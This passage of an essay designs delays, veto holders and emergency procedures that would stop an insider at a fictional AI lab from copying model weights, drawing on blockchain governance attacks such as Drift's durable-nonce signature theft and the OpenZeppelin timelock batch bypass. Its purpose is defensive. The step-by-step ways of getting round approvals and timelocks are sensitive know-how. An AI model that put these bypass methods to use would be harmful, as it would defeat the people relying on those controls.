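Requiring more approvals doesn't help if one person can control them all. emergencyCommit had a higher threshold than the normal route, but it still failed because both counted votes from the same source and the attacker could borrow enough to meet either threshold. A lab would make a similar mistake if it required four signatures instead of two and all four signers reported to the director. The extra approvers should include people whose jobs the director doesn't control, such as a board member or an outside evaluator. They will probably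 take longer to respond, although the emergency councils in Elem and Talmon's study were still quick.

Finally, the lab can require a review afterwards. The signers of Beanstalk's multisig must tell Beanstalk's users which powers they used, how serious the problem was and what the users need to decide next. A review may discourage abuse by people who expect to stay in their jobs, and can expose a false emergency before anyone repeats it. But it happens after any copying, so it doesn't justify an emergency path that permits copying. The reviewer needs to be someone who didn't approve the emergency action, with access to the full logs rather than a summary written by the people under review.

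### A live intrusion at the fictional lab

At 02:10 on a Saturday, the engineer on duty gets an alarm. Someone is using a colleague's stolen account to read parts of the weights, and a fault in the access software is counting one approval twice. She immediately suspends the account and temporarily blocks all staff from reading the weights. Customers can keep using the model because the servers that run it have already loaded the weights.

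By 05:00 the security team has a repair. Replacing the access software would take fourteen days. The lab can instead add a separate check in front of the existing software:

```
allow a request, if:  the existing software allows it
                 and  the emergency check allows it
```

The emergency check refuses any request in which both approvals come from the same person. It couldn't approve anything that the existing software refuses, even if the director had written it herself. It therefore meets the lab's test for a tightening and can start at once, provided that it runs separately, can't read the weights, and doesn't block anyone's power to inspect or cancel changes. The permanent repair can then go through its fourteen-day wait. Publishing the notice is also less dangerous, because the emergency check already blocks the fault the notice reveals.

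This method fails if the intruder can take over the server that runs the existing software, because they could then switch off the extra check or go round it. The lab would have to keep the weights offline until it had rebuilt the server with software that had already been through the normal wait. If every earlier version has the same fault, the lab has to choose between a long shutdown and trusting new software before it has been through that wait.

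Ending the pause gives staff their access back, so it would count as a loosening under the subset test and require a seven-day wait. An engineer who knew that a false alarm would stop work for a week might hesitate to use the pause. To avoid this, the lab can treat a pause as a temporary layer over the access policy. Removing that layer only restores rules that have already been through their objection period, so the lab can do it as soon as a second person confirms that the fault is blocked.

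On Saturday afternoon, the lab wants outside investigators to read the server logs. This gives new people access, so it needs the emergency path. The lab's emergency group consists of the head of security, the head of infrastructure, a researcher, a member of the board's safety committee and an outside evaluator. Four of the five must agree, so the board member, the evaluator or both have to sign. The permission names each investigator, covers the logs but not the weights, and ends after 48 hours.

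The director now suggests copying the weights to a partner company's servers, in case the intruder is still inside the building's network. That might be sensible, but she would also suggest it if she wanted to use the intrusion to get a private copy. Nobody can reliably tell which it is on a Saturday night, so the lab excludes outside copies from the emergency path and disconnects the servers instead. If it might need a backup elsewhere, it should arrange one in advance through the normal fourteen-day procedure.

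| Action during the intrusion | Who can approve it | Wait | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account's access to the weights, or pause all reading of them by staff | The engineer on duty | None | After 3 days, unless a second person confirms it |
| Add a check that can only refuse requests | Two approvers | None | When the permanent repair takes effect, or after 21 days |
| Let named investigators read the logs | Four of the emergency group | None | After 48 hours, with one renewal allowed |
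| Appoint a new approver | Two approvers | 7 days | No set end |
| Copy the weights to outside servers, or remove someone's power to cancel changes | Two approvers | 14 days | No set end |

The intrusion also affects changes that were already waiting. Suppose the director's night-team proposal is due to start at 15:00 on Monday, but the head of security has spent the weekend dealing with the intruder and hasn't read the notice. Beanstalk's rules require the multisig to cancel any proposal still being voted on when it makes an emergency upgrade, and to resubmit it later. The lab can set its deployment system to block loosenings while an emergency is open. The proposal's start time and its deadline of 15:00 on Thursday stay the same, so if the emergency lasts past the deadline, the director's approval lapses and she has to start again.

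Anyone who can declare an emergency could use that power to hold up legitimate changes. A declaration by one engineer should therefore end after a day unless the emergency group extends it with four signatures, the same number it needs to admit the investigators.

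## Giving someone the power to stop a change

A delay warns people about a change, but what they can do about it depends on their powers. At the fictional lab, only the head of security can cancel the director's night-team proposal. If he is ill, or the director persuades him to allow it, nobody else who has read the notice can stop the change.

Blockchain users have responded to harmful changes in five main ways. A veto holder can cancel the change, and while voting is still open, token holders can outvote it. Users can withdraw their money or bargain with the person behind the change. As a last resort, the people who run the network can halt it or, as Ethereum's users did in 2016, split it in two. Occasionally, exposing the plan is enough to stop it. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that in early 2022 Justin Sun presumably borrowed a large amount of Maker's governance token to sway a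 vote, then returned it without voting after people noticed.

### Indexed Finance: a vote, then a payment

The first attack on Indexed Finance, in November 2023, became public by luck. Few people still followed the project, which had about $90,000 left. According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, someone who spotted the malicious proposal demanded a share of the proceeds to stay quiet. The attacker apparently refused, so the blackmailer told Laurence Day, a former contributor, who alerted his 30,000 followers on X. Token holders then narrowly outvoted the attacker.

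They had also missed an easier way to stop the attacker. He sold his tokens before voting ended, which left him with fewer than he needed to make a proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that anyone could then have cancelled his proposal, but nobody did.

The defenders' only means of stopping the second attacker was their proposal to lock the funds away forever. It would run before the attacker's proposal, and he couldn't vote it down because he had bought his tokens after voting on it began.

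The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts* reports that Dillon Kellar, one of the founders, offered $10,000 and threatened to burn the entire treasury if the attacker refused. The attacker asked for $17,000, then took the original offer with four hours left and cancelled the proposal.

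The threat was believable because the defenders would lose the money whether they destroyed it or the attacker took it. An AI lab couldn't make the same threat so easily. If the director copies the weights, the lab still has its own copy, so it would lose something very valuable by deleting the model to thwart her. A director who wants the model for the power it gives her may also refuse any sum the lab could offer.

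### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound's token holders also had to bargain. On 24 July 2024, the Golden Boys, a group led by a pseudonymous token holder, Humpy, proposed that Compound invest 499,000 of its COMP governance tokens, worth about $24 million, in the group's own product. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the public record of the proposal, describes a contract meant to reassure critics. The Golden Boys' multisig could invest or withdraw the tokens only with permission granted through Compound's timelock. Compound could permit a withdrawal, but it relied on the multisig to carry it out.

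The DAO had rejected two earlier proposals from the group. This one passed on 28 July with 51.84% of the votes, Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*. According to Unchained, some estimates suggested that the tokens would have given Humpy enough votes to influence later decisions.

The approved transfer had to wait in Compound's timelock, where the proposer could cancel it but ordinary token holders couldn't. Bryan Colligan of the firm Alpha Growth offered Humpy a deal. If Humpy cancelled the proposal, Compound would create a product that paid a return to people who locked up their COMP. If Humpy refused, Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290, which would install a new voting contract and take away the power of the delegate behind Proposal 289. The Defiant quotes the offer, which expired just before midnight on 29 July.

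Humpy accepted. Tally lists Proposal 289 as cancelled, and The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* reports that blockchain data show the $24 million transfer was cancelled.

What Compound gave in return is less clear. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* describes a plan to pay 30% of current and future market reserves to people who locked up COMP. Blockworks says only that the DAO would consider sharing revenue, through a product it already planned. To end the immediate threat, Compound also agreed to drop a proposal for a new two-day delay on future approvals of funds, which would have been a defence against later threats.

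Aave, another lending platform, has a guardian that can veto an approved proposal and force a new vote. A guardian at Compound could have stopped the transfer without offering Humpy anything. But it would have overturned a vote that Humpy's side had won under the rules. People disagreed about whether Proposal 289 was an attack or an unpopular investment, and anyone who holds a veto has to make that kind of judgement.

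### Neutron and the halt of Cosmos Hub

In September 2026 an attacker spent about $20,200 on governance tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode in June, and used them to pass a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover". The proposal gave the attacker control of two applications holding about $9.5 million. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), a summary of a report in The Defiant, the attacker committed the tokens only 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed. If so, opponents had almost no time to outvote the attacker.

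People could therefore respond only after the attacker had taken control. Pausing Neutron trapped about $5 million. The attacker had already moved other money to Cosmos Hub, a related blockchain, so the validators, who run the computers that check and add new transactions, stopped all of Cosmos Hub. According to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, the halt secured another 1.2 million ATOM, Cosmos Hub's currency, worth over $2.2 million. But about $1.8 million had already reached Ethereum, where the halt had no effect.

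Nobody could use Cosmos Hub for just over 24 hours, while the validators agreed to move the attacker's ATOM to a multisig run by a group of validator companies. White puts the amount at about 1.73 million ATOM in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, while Whale Alert gives 1.23 million, which is closer to Protos' figure. Validators who can take money from a thief's account can also take it from anyone else's, so users have to trust them to identify thieves correctly.

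Bystanders can lose transactions as well as time. After a theft from Tectonic, an application on the Cronos blockchain, validators restarted Cronos from a point before the theft. The Defiant's *Cronos Restarts Chain by Rolling State Back to Before the Tectonic Exploit* reports that this erased close to two hours of everyone else's transactions. The restart didn't recover the $6.29 million that had already moved to Ethereum.

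The fictional lab would face the same limit if it took the weights offline, because it couldn't reach a copy already on someone else's servers.

### How Lido lets users lengthen the delay

Lido's users can delay a change before it takes effect, and leave if nobody withdraws it. Lido stakes its users' ether, which means committing it to validators who help run Ethereum in return for a reward. Users receive a token, stETH, that represents their share, but holders of a different token, LDO, vote on Lido's rules, so the voters may not be the people whose money is at risk. Lido's *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* proposes a way for users to show they are serious about leaving, which gives them bargaining power.

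Leaving takes time because Ethereum processes all validators' withdrawals through a single queue with limited capacity. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, large withdrawals can take weeks or months. Lido's normal delay is only three days.

Users object by depositing their stETH in an escrow, which holds the tokens in a smart contract nobody can alter. They can also deposit wstETH, a "wrapped" version of the token, or the receipt for a withdrawal they have requested. The effect depends on what share of all stETH the objectors have together deposited.

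| Share of stETH in the escrow | What happens to approved changes |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | They can take effect after the normal three days |
| From 1% to just under 10% | All of them stop for 5 to 45 days, with more opposition bringing a longer delay |
| 10% or more | All of them stop until the objectors have finished withdrawing, which Lido calls a "rage quit" |

Lido's *LIP-28* explains that while changes are blocked, LDO holders can still approve proposals but can't carry them out. If they cancel the disputed change, users can take back their deposits, and Lido's *Dual Governance 101* says governance then returns to normal.

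Suppose there are 9 million stETH, and on day 0 LDO holders approve a change that would let someone take users' tokens. The change could take effect on day 3. By day 1, users have deposited 45,000 stETH, or 0.5% of the total. Lido's website shows a yellow warning, which Lido sets to appear when deposits reach 30% of the first threshold, but the delay stays at three days.

On day 2 the deposits reach 90,000, or 1%, and all changes stop for at least five days. More users join, and the total climbs to 495,000, or 5.5%. LIP-28 describes the delay as growing proportionately. If it rises in a straight line from 5 days at 1% to 45 days at 10%, the delay is now:

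```
5 + (5.5 − 1) / (10 − 1) × (45 − 5)  =  25 days
```

Counted from day 2, that blocks the change until about day 27. (The result is approximate, because the real schedule adds some fixed periods.)

If LDO holders still refuse to cancel the change and the deposits reach 900,000 tokens, the rage quit begins. If Ethereum's queue could pay out 30,000 of these tokens a day, the objectors would need 30 days to leave, and the change couldn't take effect until they had. Users who never deposited their tokens would still have money in Lido at the end unless they had withdrawn it separately. Objectors who deposited withdrawal receipts face a further lock of 60 to 180 days, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*.

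This protection holds up every change, including harmless ones, but few people could tie up enough money to use it just to cause trouble. Lido held $33 billion when Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software mathematically, reviewed the design, so 1% was about $330 million. This also means that a small holder can't delay anything without many allies. Runtime Verification proved that a block must end within a time that depends on the highest level of opposition, unless the objectors start a rage quit.

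### Veto holders who are captured, absent or obstructive

A veto holder may report to the person she is supposed to restrain. Feichtinger and colleagues argue that bribing delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, could be much cheaper than bribing the holders themselves. Delegates don't own the tokens, so they lose nothing directly if an attack makes the price fall. The head of security has even less incentive to resist, because he gains nothing personally by cancelling the director's proposal and may lose his job. Feichtinger and colleagues note that most delegates are publicly known and risk their reputations, which suggests that staff should at least know who holds the lab's veto.

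A more ordinary problem is that veto holders may be away or not paying attention. Nobody noticed the proposal behind the Synthetify theft until it had passed. Afterwards, Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of the Solana blockchain, called for councils with a veto. When Blockworks (2023) asked whether a council would have helped if it hadn't noticed either, he replied, "Pay the council to pay attention!" At Indexed Finance, anyone could cancel the first proposal once the attacker had sold his tokens, but it was nobody's job to check. The lab should therefore give each veto holder working time to read notices and a deputy to cover holidays.

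A veto holder can also block good changes, perhaps to extract a favour or protect her own position. Maker, now called Sky, had an emergency shutdown that let holders of enough tokens close the system, which carried a similar danger. Maker has since withdrawn it, and Elem and Talmon cite the risk of someone triggering it maliciously and the enormous work of unwinding everything. At the lab, a veto holder who could cancel her own removal could stay in the role indefinitely, so only the other veto holders should be able to cancel that change.

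### One person, a committee or a longer delay

Protecting against absent veto holders can make obstruction worse. Suppose each veto holder has a 20% chance of failing to act against a harmful change and a 5% chance of wrongly trying to cancel a good one. If they act independently, the results are:

| Who can cancel | Harmful change gets through | Good change gets cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 5% |
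| Any one of five | 0.03% | 23% |
| Any two of five | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |

If any one of five people can cancel a change, harmful changes almost never get through, but the lab loses nearly a quarter of its good ones. Requiring two of the five to agree stops more harmful changes than a single veto holder would and blocks fewer good ones. The two need time to consult each other, but an extra day matters much less in a seven-day objection period than during a live theft.

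The percentages are invented, and their exact values matter less than the assumption that the five people act independently. If all five report to the director, she may be able to silence them together, which would make the committee little better than one person. They would also tend to make the same mistake if they all relied on the same misleading summary.

A weaker power is to lengthen the objection period without cancelling the change. The lab can give this power to far more people, because a mistaken objection costs a fixed number of days. Each change should allow only one extension, or objectors could postpone it for ever:

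```
extend(id, person):
    require person is a member of staff
    require records[id].state == WAITING
    require now < records[id].ready_at
    require records[id] has no earlier extension
    records[id].ready_at  += 14 days
    records[id].lapses_at += 14 days
    record the extension and publish the new times
```

Suppose a junior researcher objects to the night-team proposal, which could otherwise start on Monday 12 October. The objection delays the start to 26 October and moves the deadline for using the approval from 15 to 29 October. If the deadline didn't move, the approval would lapse before anyone could use it, and the researcher would in effect have a veto.

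An extension gives the researcher two more weeks to find evidence and persuade a veto holder. It also helps if the veto holders are away when the notice comes out. But if none of them acts by 26 October, the engineer on duty can start the update.

### The public has no exit

Lido can rely on a longer delay because its users can withdraw their money during it. The public has no similar way to avoid the effects of a misused AI model. The lab's customers can cancel their subscriptions and its employees can resign, but neither step protects them if the director uses a private copy of the model to run an influence campaign or break into computer systems. Many of the people affected may never have used the lab's products.

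An AI lab's customers also have less bargaining power than Lido's depositors. Lido would lose at least a tenth of its deposits in a rage quit, so LDO holders have a reason to compromise before one starts. An AI lab would lose revenue if many customers left, but most customers will never hear about a change to its internal access rules. The director may also care more about controlling the model than about the lab's revenue.

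The people at risk from a change at Lido can object to it themselves. At the lab, the employees who understand a change would bear only a small part of the harm, and objecting could damage their careers. Most of the harm would fall on people who don't know the notice exists. Someone with a duty to the public as well as the company therefore has to hold a veto on their behalf, and the director mustn't be able to dismiss that person or cut off her pay.

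The lab could appoint five veto holders: the head of security, a researcher elected by colleagues, a member of the board's safety committee, and two evaluators from different outside organisations. Any two could cancel a change, but nobody could vote on a change they had proposed or approved. A government official could take one of the outside seats, but shouldn't be able to decide alone, because the government might want the model for itself or want to delay the lab's work. Even with these rules, the veto holders might not be willing to oppose a determined director.

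For changes that make the weights easier to read or copy, the lab should also reverse the default, so that if any employee has objected and the veto holders do nothing, the change does not go ahead. The deployment system would then make the change only if four of the five veto holders had voted to allow it before the new deadline. Two veto holders who oppose a change can stop it under either voting rule, but under this one the existing access rule also stays in force if they are absent or afraid to act.

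The stricter rule makes obstruction easier, because two members who never answer their messages can block a useful change. If that happened to the night team, its engineers would keep waiting for a second approver, but a theft of the weights could not be undone. The rule would be hard to justify for routine changes, such as giving a new employee ordinary access.

Under this arrangement, if the junior researcher objects, the director needs four votes by 29 October. Even if she persuades the head of security and the elected researcher, she still needs two votes from people who don't work for her.

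## Keeping the delay itself from being removed

Instead of trying to win those votes, the director could try to change the rules that require them. She might propose cutting the fourteen-day delay to zero, or replacing the veto holders with her friends. If such a proposal takes effect faster than the change she wants, the long delay won't stop her. Attackers took about $285 million from the trading platform Drift on 1 April 2026, when its most powerful account had no delay.

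### The attack on Drift

Drift's customers trade, lend and borrow on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled Drift's administrative powers through a multisig, and any two members could act for the council.

The attackers spent about six months getting close to Drift's contributors. In *Inside the Drift Exploit*, Choudhury (2026) reports that people posing as a trading firm approached the contributors at conferences in autumn 2025. They deposited more than $1 million of their own money, joined working sessions and met the contributors again in person in early 2026. One contributor copied the group's code repository, which ran hidden software, and another installed a wallet app the group had supplied. Choudhury thinks this probably let the attackers reach the council's signers. Drift (2026) later reported that the security company Mandiant had attributed the attack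 to UNC6862, a North Korean group.

The attackers got two signers to sign transactions that handed over control of Drift, probably by presenting the transactions as routine. They didn't steal the signers' keys, and the security firm Cyfrin notes that all the signers used cold wallets, which keep keys offline. The attackers then stored the signatures using a Solana feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) and QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reconstruct what happened next.

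| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two of them linked to council members |
| 27 March | Drift moves control to a new multisig with one old signer and four new ones; the signatures collected so far stop working |
| 30 March | A durable nonce account appears for a member of the new council; the attackers again have two signatures |
| 1 April, about 16:04 | Drift makes a routine test withdrawal |
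| 1 April, 16:05:18 | The attackers submit a transaction that proposes a new administrator and records the first approval |
| 1 April, 16:05:19 | A second transaction adds the other approval and carries out the change |
| The next 12 minutes or so | The attackers empty Drift's main vaults |

The attackers used their administrator powers to make Drift accept their own nearly worthless token as collateral for loans, and took control of the price at which Drift valued it. They also raised the withdrawal limits. According to the research firm Four Pillars, they did all of this in a single transaction. Drift then treated them as customers with hundreds of millions of dollars in collateral and let them borrow real assets. Several firms had audited Drift's code, and it worked as designed throughout the attack. Early estimates put the loss at about $285 million, while Drift's *Recovery plan for affected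 users* gives a total of $295.4 million.

### Whether Drift had a delay to lose

Accounts differ on whether the move to the new multisig on 27 March removed an existing delay. Choudhury says it did, and describes the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours". That range sounds more like a description of common practice than a setting someone read from Drift's old multisig, and Choudhury cites no transaction to confirm it.

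BlockSec, QuillAudits and Four Pillars report a delay of zero at the time of the attack, and none mentions an earlier delay. ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog*, a summary of an analysis by the security firm SlowMist, says only that Drift did not set a timelock when it changed the multisig. According to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, Drift's own timeline attributes the move to a change in the council's membership. There is good evidence that the new council started without a delay, but not that the old council had one.

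It's also unclear whether the move weakened Drift's approval rule. OneKey's *Drift Exploit Raises Red Flags* (2026) repeats a report that the threshold changed to two of five that week, but BlockSec writes that two signatures were already enough on 23 March.

Either way, the delay was a setting of the multisig, so a new multisig had its own setting. If the old council had been subject to a 72-hour delay, the transfer of control would have waited 72 hours, but every later change could have taken effect immediately. At the fictional lab, the delay should therefore belong to the deployment system that guards the weights. If it belonged to the group of approvers, replacing the group could remove it.

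Security and research firms have since said how long Drift's delay should have been. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* recommends at least 24 hours for administrative actions and 48 to 72 hours for market changes, while Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours.

A delay of that length would have given Drift a chance to stop the attack. The two signatures would still have been enough to start the wait, and somebody would have had to notice the pending change of administrator and block it. Four Pillars reports that Drift first warned users about two hours after the attack began, when a large part of its money was already gone. A pending change of administrator is much harder to notice than empty vaults, but it is rare and would have named an unfamiliar address, which monitoring software can easily detect. The attackers might also have first tricked the same two signers into setting the delay to zero.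 A delay would have stopped that only if changes to the delay also had to wait.

### Approvals that never expire

An ordinary Solana transaction contains a blockhash, a short code that identifies a recent block. The network rejects the transaction once that block is more than a minute or two old. Solana's *Durable nonces* describes a way to replace the blockhash with a value stored in a special account. The signature then stays valid until someone changes that value. According to BlockSec, a signer who regrets the approval can't withdraw it unless whoever controls the account changes the value.

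Without durable nonces, the attackers would have had to submit the first signature within a minute or two of getting it. The malicious proposal would then have been visible on the blockchain, with one approval, while they worked on the second signer. Durable nonces let them keep both approvals private and use them a second apart. They could also choose when to attack, and they did so about a minute after Drift's test withdrawal had shown everything was working normally.

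OtterSec's *Solana multisig security* had warned in February 2025, more than a year earlier, that an attacker could collect durable-nonce signatures from people who couldn't see what they were signing and use them at some unknown later time. It proposed a safer routine that depends on signatures expiring. The team first checks that no signer has a durable nonce account. One person signs and submits, everyone waits two minutes for any other signature to expire, and the team looks for unexpected transactions before the next person signs.

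Durable nonces have legitimate uses. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces* explains that some users, such as companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers, need more time to produce a signature than the normal limit allows. Solana gives the example of a finance chief in Tokyo and a controller in New York who can't both approve a payment within 90 seconds.

In November 2026, Solana developers proposed removing durable nonces. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the proposal, SIMD-0723, would require every transaction to use a recent blockhash. It would take effect no earlier than 5 May 2027, and only once a replacement was available, with about six months for users to switch. Possible replacements would let programs on the blockchain manage long-lived approvals. Each program's developers would then be responsible for letting people revoke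 those approvals, and could introduce new kinds of errors in doing so.

A company can choose a limit between ninety seconds and forever. The fictional lab already cancels an approved change that nobody carries out by its deadline, but that clock starts only when the change is published. Nothing yet limits the age of the signatures behind it. The director could get the head of infrastructure to sign a proposal in March, during a busy week, and publish it in September after he has left. The lab can prevent this with three more conditions in its scheduling procedure:

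```
schedule(change, serial, approvals):
    require every signature is less than 2 days old
    require every signer is still an approver
    require no signer has withdrawn approval
    ...
```

The second condition makes stolen approvals useless, as Drift's move to a new multisig accidentally did with the first batch. The attackers replaced that batch in only three days, so the condition has to be combined with better checks on what people sign. Drift plans to have its signers use dedicated devices and confirm the content of each transaction outside the main signing screen. It also plans to disable durable nonces for all signers and put timelocks on critical administrative actions. At the lab, each approver should read the exact change in the policy repository on her own machine, not in a message from the director.

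### The flaw in OpenZeppelin's timelock

Even a timelock that protects its own settings can fail because of a mistake in its code. In August 2021 a researcher found that anyone who could execute changes in OpenZeppelin's TimelockController could take it over without waiting out the delay. Executors were supposed to be able to run only changes that someone else had scheduled.

The fault was in a function that runs several steps as a batch. It ran the steps first and checked afterwards whether the batch had completed its wait. This seemed safe because a failed check on a blockchain undoes everything the transaction has done. But OpenZeppelin explains that a batch could change the answer to the check while it was running:

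```
Step 1:  set the minimum delay to zero
Step 2:  give the attacker the power to schedule changes
Step 3:  use that power to schedule this same batch, with no delay
Check:   has this batch been scheduled, and is its wait over?   Yes
```

The attacker could add further steps to remove everyone else's powers, and would then control all the assets the timelock held. The fix was to check the batch before running it as well as afterwards. Without the second check, an executor could run the same batch more than once.

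OpenZeppelin found 316 copies of the contract in use and sorted them by risk. Nine were at critical risk because their owners had let anyone execute changes, and another 38 were at high risk. OpenZeppelin found no assets at risk in the critical group. In the only known use of the flaw, a project protected itself by bypassing its own delay to withdraw the public's right to execute changes.

The TimelockController's tests had run every line of its code, and at least one other person had reviewed every change to the library, but neither precaution caught an error in the order of the steps. The lab's procedure avoids this error by making all its checks first and marking a change as done before applying it. Its deployment system could still have a similar fault if a change could edit the records the system uses to check that change. A change to the access policy should therefore have no permission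 to write to the queue, the clock or the list of approvers. Someone outside the team that built the system should also try to break it, especially with changes that affect the system itself.

### Rules for changing the delay

A lab that makes people wait before shortening a delay has to decide how long that wait should be. Call the present delay D. The director wants to copy the weights, and she can either wait out D or shorten the delay first:

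```
D = the present delay
d = the new, shorter delay
s = the wait before the shortening takes effect

direct route:    she can copy after  D
two-step route:  she can copy after  s + d

The two-step route is never quicker if  s + d >= D.
Since d could be zero, this requires    s >= D.
```

With a fourteen-day delay on outside copies and a seven-day wait for shortening it, the director could have her copy in seven days. If the shortening has to wait the full fourteen days, she gains no time. (This relies on the deployment system fixing each change's start time on publication.)

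The two-step route could still help her avoid attention. A notice headed "Copy the weights to outside servers" would alarm people, but one headed "Reduce the delay on infrastructure changes" sounds routine. If the new delay is zero, she can then make the harmful change without warning. The lab should therefore set a minimum for each delay, such as seven days for anything that exposes the weights. The notice of a reduction should also list every kind of change that would become quicker.

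The length of the delay is only one of several settings the director could attack.

| What the director changes | How it would help her | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The veto holders, or the number of votes they need | Nobody could cancel her next proposal | 14 days, during which the present veto holders keep their powers |
| The list of changes that must wait | She could reclassify outside copies as routine | The delay that applied before the reclassification |
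| The people who receive notices, or how they receive them | Her next notice would go to people who won't object | 14 days, with the announcement sent to the old recipients in the old way |
| The group that approves changes, or the system that enforces the delay | The replacement might have no delay, like Drift's new multisig | 14 days, and the replacement starts with every existing delay |
| Any rule in this table | She could repeal the rule first and use the gap afterwards | 14 days |

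Adding a recipient to the notice list can take effect at once, because it takes nothing away from anyone. Removing a recipient has to wait out the delay, and the person being removed should be told directly. Otherwise, notice of the removal might go only to the people who remain on the list.

Organisations can have ordinary reasons to change who controls a delay. For instance, *Governance Update*, from the Ethereum rollup Scroll, proposes moving administrative control of the project's timelock contracts to a new multisig while it looks for a cheaper or better-suited security council. Staff would find it hard to tell such a reorganisation from the start of a power grab. Under the rules they don't have to, because the old protections stay in force until the wait is over in both cases.

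A check can also disappear without anyone approving its removal. ENS's veto council was due to expire on 24 July 2026, according to avsa.eth's proposal *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, which ENS marks as rejected. Automatic expiry is useful for an emergency power to grant access, because the access rules become stricter again when the power lapses, but they become looser when a veto expires. At the lab, a veto holder's term should end only when a successor takes over, and if the board delays the appointment, the other veto holders should be able to name a temporary replacement.

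### Who keeps the time at a company

On a blockchain, many independent computers apply the timelock's rules, and no single administrator can make them skip a step. The fictional lab's deployment system runs on the lab's own machines, and whoever has the password to them may report to the director.

The simplest arrangement is to trust the company's own administrators. This restrains everyone without administrator rights, including the director if the administrators refuse to help her. But an administrator could set the time server forward by fourteen days, edit the record of a cancelled change, or change the access rule directly on the servers, perhaps because her manager told her it was urgent. The company can make this harder by giving the time server, the deployment system and the access servers to different teams, so that bypassing the delay takes help from several people. If all the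 teams answer to the same executive, that executive can still order each of them to help.

Some cloud services let customers set limits that they can't later undo. S3 Object Lock, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), prevents people from deleting or overwriting stored files for a set period. In its "compliance" mode, nobody in the customer's account can shorten that period, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. In the weaker "governance" mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. AWS Backup Vault Lock gives similar protection to backups. In its compliance mode, the customer can still remove the lock during a cooling-off period of at least three days, after which the lock is permanent.

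These features protect data from deletion, but neither could serve as the lab's timelock, because they don't delay changes to permissions or stop a person who has permission from reading or copying a locked file. They could preserve the notices, signatures and access logs, so that the director could loosen a rule but not destroy the evidence that she had done it. The lab could still lose the records by closing its account. It also has to trust Amazon to honour the lock, or, if it belongs to a cloud company, its own colleagues.

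**Hardware.** The lab could encrypt the weights and keep the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. If the device had its own clock, much like the clockwork on the inside of the bank's door, it could hold a new access rule for fourteen days before applying it. An administrator could not shorten the delay remotely by changing the time server.

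The device is only as reliable as the procedure for updating and replacing it. Someone has to be able to install new software on it, and someone probably holds a spare copy of the key in case the device breaks. Either person could get round the delay, as could the manufacturer if it can sign an update that removes the check. The device also doesn't prevent people from approving unwise instructions. Four Pillars recommends such modules for people who sign blockchain transactions, but notes that a signer who misunderstands a transaction can still approve it with one. When the lab's servers run the model, they hold the decrypted weights in memory, where a server administrator might be able to copy them.

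**An outside key holder.** The lab could instead encrypt the weights so that decrypting them for a new purpose takes two keys, one held by another organisation. That organisation would use its key only after checking that the change had completed its objection period. Only this one of the four arrangements restrains everybody at the lab, including the chief executive.

Blockaid sells an automated version for blockchain projects, called Cosigner. It simulates each transaction and signs only if the result obeys the customer's rules. Blockaid argues that a rule against transferring control to unknown addresses would have stopped the Drift attack however many people the attackers had deceived. That is plausible if Drift had made Cosigner's signature compulsory, but Blockaid is describing its own product, which was not in use during the attack. Drift would also have had to include Cosigner in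 the new multisig it set up on 27 March, and could have left Cosigner out as easily as it left out a delay.

According to Blockaid, customers write the rules that Cosigner enforces, so the people who can edit those rules can decide what it will sign. Customers can also bypass Cosigner through a "designated override path". An override is sensible with any outside key holder, because the outside firm could go bankrupt or suffer a long outage, but the lab would have to protect the override as strictly as the key itself. At the lab, changes to the outside organisation's instructions should wait fourteen days, and using the override should require people whom the director can't dismiss.

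The outside organisation may also give in if the lab threatens to end its contract or a government orders it to sign, and a thief could steal its key. If three organisations share the outside key and any two can use it together, a single corrupt or unavailable organisation is less of a danger. The notice period for either side to end a contract should be longer than the longest delay, so that the lab can't dismiss all three organisations and claim the next day that it needs the override.

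| What enforces the delay | Whom it restrains | Who could still override it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's administrators | Staff without administrator rights | The administrators, or an executive who can order or replace them |
| Cloud locks on stored records | Everyone in the company's cloud account, but only from deleting or altering the records | The cloud provider, or whoever can close the account |
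| A hardware device with its own clock | Administrators who can't update or replace the device | The manufacturer, people who can install software on it or swap it, and holders of a spare key |
| An outside organisation with a required key | Everyone at the company, for any action that needs the key | The outside organisation together with an insider, or the people who control the override |

An outside key would be too slow for everyday requests to read the weights, so the lab could reserve it for changes that must wait fourteen days. The lab's own deployment system could enforce the shorter delays, with the records in locked storage. For the fourteen-day delay, the lab would send the outside organisations the hash of each change on the day it published the notice. They would count the days on their own calendars, so they wouldn't need a precise clock. If the director set the lab's time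 server forward the day after the notice, the outside organisations would still see that the hash had arrived only a day earlier.

None of this protects a copy of the weights that was never encrypted. While the lab trains its next model, the training software repeatedly saves and reloads the weights, and engineers need access to keep it running. If the lab adds the outside key only when the model is finished, the director can take one of the earlier copies. She could also store the new model on servers that the access policy doesn't mention. The fourteen-day delay would then still apply to the old model but not to the new one. The access policy should therefore cover every model from its first saved copy, on any server. Taking a model out of the policy should require the full wait and the outside key.

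## Whether AI lab staff or outsiders could act in time

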